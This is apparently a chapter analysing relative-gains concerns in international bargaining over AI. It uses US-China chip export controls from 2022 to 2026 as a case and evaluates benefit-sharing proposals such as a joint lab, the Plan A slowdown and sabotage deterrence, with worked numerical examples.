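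A state that refuses because of relative gains should also keep refusing when that is expensive, but so will some states that are bargaining hard. Suppose the deal would pay A 250 a year until a fixed date ten years away, and A hopes to get 350 a year by holding out. Signing now brings 2,500 in total, and signing after *t* years brings 350(10 − *t*), so A comes out ahead only if it waits less than about 2.9 years. If A plans to hold out for longer, it must have another reason.

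### The sequence of refusals, 2022 to 2026

The trade in AI chips between the United States and China is a useful real case because both governments refused. Washington would not sell its best chips, and when it agreed to sell some older ones, Beijing let its companies import only a few.

The American refusal followed a change of aim. The United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain technologies. In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called this a "sliding scale" approach and said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and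 Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022).

The second Trump administration relaxed this policy. In August 2025 it agreed to license the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls, in return for 15% of the revenue. That December, Trump announced that China could buy the much stronger H200 for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January 2026. Under the new rule, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will deny them.

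AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, telling Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". In August, Beijing began to grant import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

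Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25, and then stopped. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. It also says that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* ("Nvidia no longer supplies H200 AI chips to China") reports that Kress told CNBC Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to anyone. The halt may therefore have had little to do with either government.

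Washington then tightened a different control. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the same day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left large disputes over chips unresolved, with another meeting expected in December.

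### Which American reasons concern position

Sullivan's aim was plainly about relative position, and it went beyond the aims Grieco attributed to states. A country that was already ahead and feared only falling behind would not need the largest possible lead, so the speech makes the United States look more like a lead-seeker than a "defensive positionalist". But speeches are weak evidence of *k*, and Sullivan was also urging Congress to release money for American technology.

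The October announcement focused on particular uses. The bureau said China was using advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons and commit human rights abuses. If these uses were the only concern, reliable checks on buyers might have been enough.

The bureau complained about foreign governments that blocked its inspections, and set a timetable for penalising companies it couldn't inspect. After 60 days a company would go on a list of unverified buyers, and after another 60 it could face much tighter restrictions. But passing an inspection did not exempt a Chinese-owned factory from the new controls. If the factory made sufficiently advanced chips, officials would deny it American equipment by default. They would decide case by case for similar factories in China owned by multinationals.

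The January 2026 rule is a clearer test of whether better verification changes a refusal. An American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that banned users can't reach the chips remotely. With these safeguards, an exporter may get a licence to sell an H200. For chips above the rule's performance limits, the presumption of denial remains, however carefully the buyer screens its customers. Washington still objected to selling its best chips despite better verification, as it would in a relative-gains refusal. But it would also have objected if officials believed that no check could reveal what a data centre was doing from one week to the next.

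The rule's limit on quantity is more revealing. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. If Americans have bought 400,000, China may buy 200,000, and if Americans buy another 400,000, China's allowance doubles. The extra chips would help the Chinese army just as much however many Americans had bought, so fear of a particular use can't explain why the limit rises with American purchases. A wish to protect supplies at home doesn't explain it well either, because a separate condition already requires exporters to show that no American order will be delayed.

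A concern with position does explain it, and the bureau gave that reason. It said it wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This aim is more modest than Sullivan's and fits a defensive state quite well.

The partner's identity points to several motives. The November rule covers companies from every country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Haiti and the Central African Republic among those countries, and Washington does not fear that either will overtake the United States in AI. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might divert them, which is a fear of cheating that better checks might remove. January's limit on quantity,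 by contrast, applies only to China and Macau.

The November rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. If Washington objected to every Chinese gain, it would have no reason to exempt such a profitable use. It seems to have a much higher *k* for computing power that could train advanced AI than for computing power that runs recommender systems.

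It is harder to tell whether Washington would keep refusing if that were costly. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress answered that there would be no loss because enough other customers were waiting for advanced chips. If she is right, the refusal cost almost nothing, and we can't infer from it how much Washington would give up to hold China back.

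There may also be no single American motive. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule at all. The Commerce Department's own licensing had been looser. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the department had cleared buyers with ties to firms under national-security restrictions. Those approvals are hard to reconcile with a policy meant mainly to keep chips from the Chinese military, though careless screening could also explain them.

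### Whether selling for revenue contradicts the relative-gains reading

Compensation that narrows the gap should persuade a state with a positive *k*, but the 25% fee that Nvidia pays to the American government only moves money within the United States. Suppose a chip costs 40 to make and sells for 100. America gains 60 whether Nvidia keeps it all or gives the government 25. The gap narrows only if Nvidia charges more. At a price of 125, America gains 85 and the Chinese buyer gains 25 less, so the gap shrinks by 50. Without evidence that Chinese buyers paid the fee through higher prices, the fee shows little about American *k*.

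Trump cited absolute gains as his reasons for the H200 sales. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying that the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which could mean higher profits or a stronger position against China.

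Washington can also sell chips to China in order to stay ahead of it. Werbach (2025) explains in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the Trump administration saw a contest between two "stacks", or sets of chips and models that work together. It wanted as much of the world's AI as possible to run on the American stack, even when the users were Chinese, because this would speed up American innovation and preserve American leverage.

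The policy could also have changed without any change in *k*. Suppose selling the best available chip brings the United States 10 and China 40. A few years later, the same chip is well behind the best, China has substitutes, and the sale brings the United States 10 and China 15. At a *k* of 1, the United States values the sale at −20 at first and +5 later. Sullivan's old sliding scale worked this way, and Trump appears to favour something similar. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), he suggested in November 2026 that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

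So the H200 sales are compatible with the relative-gains reading, while selling China the newest chips on equal terms would be much harder to reconcile with it. But a new president had also taken office since 2022, so an analyst can't tell how much of the policy change came from the chip's age and how much from the new government's priorities.

### Why Beijing held back its own companies

Beijing seems to object to AI chips in particular rather than to American profits. If it objected to the profits, it would probably have restricted Nvidia's other products too, but Kress told CNBC that China still took about 10% of the company's shipments, for gaming, cars and workstations.

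Republic World attributes the import restrictions to a wish to depend less on American technology. This is plausible because Washington had cut off advanced chips once and could do so again. The rationing also fits this motive, since several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, enough to relieve a shortage but not to build a whole business on American supply. But the motive comes from press accounts. When China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, it spoke only of protecting "national sovereignty, security, and development interests".

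The requirement to keep most of the chips outside the mainland fits this motive less well, because Washington can cut off a chip in a foreign data centre more easily than one in Shanghai. The requirement makes more sense as protection for Chinese chipmakers, since it reserves the mainland market for them while their customers find extra computing power elsewhere. James reports that domestic chips had already cornered that market. Over a longer period the two motives merge, because a country that wants to stop depending on American chips needs companies that can replace them. An analyst could tell them apart by watching whether Beijing let in equally good chips from a friendly country, as a government that feared only an American cut-off would.

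Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips. It has used its refusal to export critical minerals as leverage. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026. A ban that a government can suspend during a truce is at least partly a bargaining tool. If Beijing admitted Blackwells in large numbers after restricting H200s, that would suggest it had refused H200s partly to bargain as well.

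Whatever the motive, the refusal hurt Chinese companies that badly needed computing power. That rules out indifference, but fear of dependence, protection or bargaining could each have been reason enough to accept the harm.

Beijing's caution can still be about position. If Washington hoped to gain leverage by getting Chinese developers to rely on American hardware, then every large purchase would have increased that leverage. Dependence is one of the two concerns on which Grieco based his argument. Beijing seems to have feared the control that Nvidia's sales would give Washington, and a lower price or a smaller American profit would not have reduced that control.

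### The case for keeping a lead

In May 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic published an unusually full argument for holding China back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and contends that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to close gaps in export controls, promote American AI abroad and stop *distillation*, in which a company trains its model on the output of a rival's. If capability doubled every six months, such a lead would make American models 4 to 16 times as capable as Chinese ones. (The conversion is an illustration.)

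Some of Anthropic's reasons concern particular uses of AI. It fears that AI would let the Chinese Communist Party automate surveillance and repression, coordinate drone swarms and break into foreign infrastructure. It also expects the party to put new AI capabilities into military use within weeks, which would leave little time to respond.

Other reasons depend on the gap itself. Anthropic thinks a lead would help democracies get favourable terms from authoritarian states. It also argues that when companies are closely matched, they are pressured to release models before making them safe, and governments become reluctant to regulate. The safety argument applies equally to a Chinese lead of the same size, so Anthropic needs its claims about repression and democracy to explain why the lead should be American.

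Under the earlier tests, Anthropic's proposal is largely a relative-gains refusal. None of its three main policies would let China buy advanced chips in exchange for accepting inspections. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since Chinese models compete with its own and it accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but harm to domestic firms can lead a company to advocate a policy as easily as it can lead a government to refuse a deal.

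*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) places the conflict between the two countries' interests in the large area between catastrophe and abundance, over "relative gains and the distribution of power". Both countries want humanity to survive, and neither wants terrorists to design a pathogen with AI. If this account is right, refusals should vary by subject. Consistent with it, the two governments agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 even while blocking each other's chip trade.

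They admit that many events involve both rivalry and cooperation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry but also said Americans would benefit from its efficiency. A test that assigns each subject to either rivalry or cooperation would miss this overlap.

The two essays differ most over how Beijing would respond to a large American lead. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. Brundage and Werner think controls have slowed China but can only delay it from getting very powerful AI. They warn that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to the party's rule, it might cut corners on safety, target chip suppliers or even go to war. Anthropic's expectation is reasonable if Beijing would respond to a lead by bargaining, but looks much weaker if it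 would race, as the laggard does in one of the situations that Roussel and colleagues describe.

### Carry the case over to A and B

The chip dispute supports using a higher *k* for frontier computing than for older chips or commercial software. It can't be used to estimate *k*, because nobody has measured what each government thought the other would gain. Neither government has tried the most useful test, which would be to narrow the gap on the newest chips and see whether the other's answer changed.

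China resembles A more closely than the United States does, since it was deciding whether to accept something valuable from a stronger competitor. The United States was ahead and was deciding whether to help a rival catch up, which makes its position closer to B's. But China did not face A's choice between 50 and 300, because Washington was selling the chips, and Beijing could refuse them while continuing to develop its own.

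Even so, Beijing's response suggests that if A turns down the computing power in an offer, B should find out whether A fears a cut-off before assuming that A objects to the 700. Offering more chips from the same supplier would narrow the gap but could also make A more dependent, and so more likely to refuse.

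## Compose a share that a rival could accept

In most of the calculations so far, A could hold B at 50 by refusing. A real government in A's place would more likely refuse and then race, and B would race too. Suppose racing brings A a gain of 100 and B a gain of 600, while a deal brings 900 in all. The race then wastes 200 units, perhaps through duplicated research, extra weapons and accidents. These 200 units are the *surplus*, S, which the two sides can save by agreeing. (The calculations for A and B are again illustrations.)

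With *k* at 1, Grieco's formula gives racing a score of 100 − 500 = −400 for A and 600 + 500 = 1,100 for B. Each state will accept any deal that scores higher for it than racing, so A needs a gain of at least 167 and B needs at least 667. The *bargaining range*, the set of splits that both sides prefer to racing, therefore runs from 167 to 233 for A and is 67 units wide.

The original offer gave A 250 and B 650. When refusal kept B at 50, A wanted at least 300 and turned the offer down. Now A would accept it, but B would refuse because its share of 650 is less than it needs.

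### How wide the range is

Let *a* and *b* be what the two states gain by racing, so that a deal brings *a* + *b* + S. A accepts a gain of *x* when

(1 + *k*)*x* − *k*(*a* + *b* + S − *x*) ≥ (1 + *k*)*a* − *kb*

which simplifies to

*x* ≥ *a* + *k*S/(1 + 2*k*)

B's condition has the same form, so each state insists on its racing gain plus *k*S/(1 + 2*k*). If both have the same *k*, the part of the surplus left to bargain over is

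S − 2*k*S/(1 + 2*k*) = S/(1 + 2*k*)

| *k* on both sides | Range for A's gain | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 300 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 133 to 267 | 133 |
| 1 | 167 to 233 | 67 |
| 5 | 191 to 209 | 18 |
| 10 | 195 to 205 | 10 |

Concern about relative gains narrows the range of splits that both states would accept but never eliminates it. Both will always accept a split that gives each state what it could get by racing plus half the surplus. Here that means 200 for A and 700 for B. An equal split of the 900 fails because it leaves B 150 short of what it could get by racing. If A's government thinks only an equal split is fair, someone will have to explain this to it, preferably someone it trusts.

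These figures assume that B values its lead. If B fears only falling behind, it will settle for 600 at any *k*, and A's gain can be as high as 300. Both states could then accept the original offer.

### Why a deal can still fail

Both governments have to guess what a race would bring. Suppose A thinks it would gain 150 and B 550, while B thinks it would gain 650 and A only 50. Each now expects 50 units more for itself than before. A therefore asks for at least 217 and B for at least 717, which is more than the 900 available, so no split satisfies both. The range of acceptable splits narrows by the two sides' combined excess optimism, here 100 units, and it was only 67 units wide. With *k* at zero, the same disagreement would have left a range of 100.

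Some gains, such as a veto or the site of a research centre, also can't be split. If the parties can divide the 900 only in blocks of 150, A's closest options are 150 and 300, which both fall outside the range of 167 to 233. A side payment can fix this unless the indivisible gain is so valuable that no payment makes up for losing it.

The hardest case is a promise that B can break. Suppose the deal gives A 200, but if B cheats, A gets nothing and B takes all 900. A should sign only if it thinks B is at least 83% likely to deliver when *k* is 1, or at least 50% likely when *k* is zero. Relative concern makes a broken promise worse because A loses its share to the state it fears.

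### Compensation

Giving A more moves the split along the range but doesn't widen the range. When *k* is 1, A values each unit that B hands over at 3, one for the unit itself and two because the gap narrows by two, and B loses the same amount.

A larger surplus widens the range. If each side expected 50 less from racing, S would rise to 300, and A's gain could be anywhere from 150 to 250. Convincing both governments that a race is dangerous may therefore help a deal more than improving the payment to one of them.

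### Share benefits and leave power alone

*Benefit-sharing* means giving another state AI-derived goods that leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. Medicines, clean energy, disaster insurance and AI models built for a single task such as diagnosis mostly fit this description. So does supervised network access to a general model a generation or two behind the provider's best. *Power-sharing* means giving another state AI capability or control that changes the balance of power, such as unsupervised use of the best models or a vote on what those models may do.

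The distinction matters because *k* should be lower for harmless goods. Suppose it is 0.25 for consumer goods and 1 for computing power, on both sides, and compare a race with this deal:

| | Racing: consumer goods | Racing: computing power | Deal: consumer goods | Deal: computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's gain** | 70 | 30 | 200 | 50 |
| **B's gain** | 400 | 200 | 430 | 220 |

A gains 250 in total and B gains 650. B refused this split when *k* was 1 for everything, but now both accept it because the deal raises A's score from −153 to +23 and B's from 853 to 878. The gap in computing power is 170 with or without the deal, and nearly all the trade is in goods that neither side fears. With computing power settled this way, any share of consumer goods between 83 and 217 would satisfy both, a range twice as wide as before.

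A negotiator can therefore agree on the dangerous goods early, keep the gap between the rivals in those goods no wider than a race would make it, and bargain over everything else.

However, large gifts blur the distinction, because a recipient can spend a fortune on an army if nobody can take the fortune back. Benefits may also be too little to get B what it wants. If B wants A to stop building advanced AI, A would be giving up power in return for comfort. The Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped to rebuild Western Europe after 1945, is a precedent for sharing on a large scale, but the countries that took the money were becoming allies, and the Soviet Union turned it down.

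### Make the promise hold

B will prefer to share things that it can withdraw, such as network access, and those are the things A has least reason to count on. Several arrangements would help:

- B pays in advance, or puts assets where a third country will release them to A if B defaults.
- The deal proceeds in small steps, so that neither side is ever far ahead of the other in what it has given up.
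- A halts its own AI programme without dismantling it.

The last greatly reduces the confidence A needs. In the earlier calculation, A ended up with nothing if B cheated, and needed 83% confidence. Suppose instead that A can restart its programme if B cheats and still gain 80, while B gains 620. A then needs only 38%.

These arrangements all depend on B still having something to lose by cheating. Once B has a decisive advantage, it can ignore sanctions and take back whatever it deposited abroad, and A's restarted programme will be too late to matter. This is the strongest objection to any promise of shared wealth. A share can meet it only if the deal prevents B from gaining a decisive lead, or if A receives the important parts before then, in forms it can keep and defend.

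### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose preventing either country from gaining a lead in AI by merging a leading laboratory from each, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would fund the merged laboratory until it was the best in the world.

They reject two simpler ideas, disarmament and a promise by each side to share its best model. Disarmament worked for nuclear weapons partly because a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up cures and growth. With a promise to share, either side could secretly build a better model and hand over the inferior one.

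The joint laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. Software is easy to copy, so both countries can have the whole model. But they can't both have the same chips, and a country with the best model and a ten-thousandth of its rival's chips would not be much better off. Goldstein and Salib therefore also want the two countries to split *inference compute*, the computing power that runs finished models, "roughly equally".

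In theory, this removes the gap. Goldstein and Salib say it would preserve the present balance of power, but that is doubtful. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. Suppose the world total doubles while capacity outside these two countries stays the same. China would have to receive four fifths of the new chips to match the United States. Washington would rightly see this as a large concession.

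In the example, an even split gives B 450. If A's racing gain stays at 100 and *k* is 1, B would accept only if it expected to gain no more than 275 from racing. So an even split suits a leader that thinks the race is close, or that winning would be nearly as dangerous as losing.

Secrecy also remains a problem. Both countries would still have other laboratories after the merger, and a government could combine what it learned from the joint project with secret work of its own. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory staying ahead of everyone, but a secret project that starts from its results needs only a small improvement to overtake it.

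### Slow down together and let the follower catch up

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a more detailed bargain called Plan A. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote a little of the scenario himself, describes the sequence. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and then move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit. Later, both raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same speed, and stop again in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. They use that AI to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

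Companies also have to publish how they train their models, although *A short summary of AI 2040* notes that the plan advises against releasing the trained models themselves. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that by both slowing progress and making research open, "you let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier".

Plan A deals with growth as well as capability. Astral Codex Ten points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise ninefold in ten years. The scenario therefore confines AI-driven growth to zones that everyone monitors, and Rodriguez and Cox describe a cap of one doubling a year. Unlike a one-off payment, these limits directly address the worry that gains accumulate.

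Other countries get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because those countries can do little with AI by themselves. If so, their share depends on goodwill. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, the Netherlands and other parts of the chip supply chain have leverage and would use it.

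#### Would both sides sign?

Friedman's main objection is that Washington is most likely to reject the concessions that would attract China. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump does not want to share the American lead, and Anthropic has argued for extending it.

This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't quite prove that no bargain exists. If there is a surplus that the parties can divide, and promises hold, the formula implies that some split is better for both than racing. A lead in AI can also be divided to some extent. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If capability doubles every four months, its models are four times as capable as China's. If a verified slowdown stretches the doubling time to a year, the same eight months make them only 1.6 times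 as capable. Washington could truthfully say it had kept its lead, and Beijing would have much less to fear from it. Publishing the research would then shorten the eight-month lead itself, so an American negotiator might want to offer publication later and more slowly than Plan A does.

Beijing may not think it needs a deal. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a confident, rising power that already leads in many industries may not accept invasive inspections just to avoid falling behind. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many sectors, rather than to build AGI (AI as able as people at most tasks). A government with that aim may expect to do well without a deal. If A expects to get 350 from racing and B expects 600, together they expect 950, which is more than the 900 on offer.

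One of the plan's authors replied to the post that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. That may be true, but it means the two governments could be interested at different times.

#### What holds the deal together

Inspectors would have to catch cheating early. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that checking AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Its outlook is much worse for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the obstacles are political. So under a deal, inspectors might verify A's and B's training runs but not their drones.

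Plan A puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia to discourage either side from walking out. The rival could quickly seize the data centres there, but the owner would destroy its machines first. Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the plan needs this because computing power piles up during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed with the machines intact, the race would restart faster and with more competitors than before.

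Relative concern makes this arrangement less stable than it looks. Suppose destroying the data centres would cost A 100 and B 300, because B's economy depends on them more. With *k* at 1, A's score rises by 100, so A has a reason to wreck the deal despite its own loss. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the same possibility about China. The post also notes that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but only a panel of experts who disagree with each other could judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. The scenario has no procedure for settling such disputes beyond bargaining and threats between the two presidents.

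Friedman reports that the people who proposed the plan individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and that they estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance. Given these odds, A should judge the offer largely by what A would hold on the day the agreement ended.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a longer delay, potentially of decades, reached in stages. A halt would stop the gap from growing, but it would also postpone much of the wealth that A and B would divide. Friedman would start smaller than either plan, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, and outside arbitration. This is probably the better place to begin, because an early failure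 would do little harm and would show each side how the other behaves.

### Threaten to sabotage the race

A could also try to improve its position without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that saw a rival about to dominate it through AI would sabotage the rival's project, and that the threat of sabotage should deter every state from seeking such dominance.

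Such a threat makes the race worth less without sharing anything. Suppose it lowers B's racing gain from 600 to 450, and B's counter-threat lowers A's from 100 to 50. The surplus doubles to 400, and with *k* at 1, A can now get between 183 and 317. The original offer of 250 is the midpoint of that range. A weak state that can credibly interfere with a strong one therefore gets better terms, even if it never carries out the threat.

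But A's threat may fail. Goldstein and Salib note that experts dispute whether a trailing country could disable its rival's AI without starting a full-scale war. The threat also gives B a reason to hide its work and spread it out, which makes inspection harder. If A wants a share, it would do better to offer to give up the threat in exchange than to rely on it indefinitely.

### What governments have agreed

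Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A Chinese scholar, Sun Chenghao, suggested leaving chip exports to separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons.

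The United States and China gave their AI dialogue different names at the September summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", both for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The two governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange was due by November, while Beijing said it was due in November.

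The channel is a sensible first agreement for two rivals, because neither gains much on the other by learning that an AI system has accidentally shut down a hospital. But InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House had left open which incidents would count and what each side would disclose. Experts told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. The experts did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

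None of these agreements divides the benefits of AI. Both texts mention "benefits" only as a subject for discussion. The closest thing to a division was in trade, where Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports a reciprocal tariff reduction covering $30 billion. InfoCom adds that it covered $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. This is roughly what one would expect from two states with a low *k* for ordinary goods and a high *k* for anything military, though equal amounts of trade need not bring equal gains.

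Unofficial talks have gone on for longer. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of discussion on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019, and the two have published reports on terminology. A treaty that capped "frontier training" would be worthless unless both sides agreed on what the term meant.

### A checklist for judging an offer

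1. Write down what each side expects from racing, as that side sees it. If the two expectations add up to more than the deal would bring, no division will work until someone changes their mind.
2. Calculate the surplus and the width S/(1 + 2*k*) at low, middle and high values of *k*. If your uncertainty about the gains is larger than the width, gather better information before making an offer.
3. Sort the goods into benefits and power. Look for any single item, such as a large block of computing power, that could change the odds in a war by itself.
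4. Check that the gap in dangerous goods is no wider than a race would make it, and adjust the split with harmless goods.
5. Compare growth rates as well as first-year gains. A fair split in year one can be a very poor one by year ten.
6. Ask what the weaker side would still hold if deliveries stopped tomorrow, and whether it could restart its own programme.
7. Estimate when the stronger side's lead could become decisive. Anything the weaker side is due to receive after that date is worth little.
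8. List what inspectors can check and what they can't. Don't trade something easy to observe for a promise that nobody can verify.
9. Work out what a collapse would cost each side. If one would lose much more, the other may want the collapse.
10. Find out who else has to agree, including chip suppliers, allies, legislatures and the next government.
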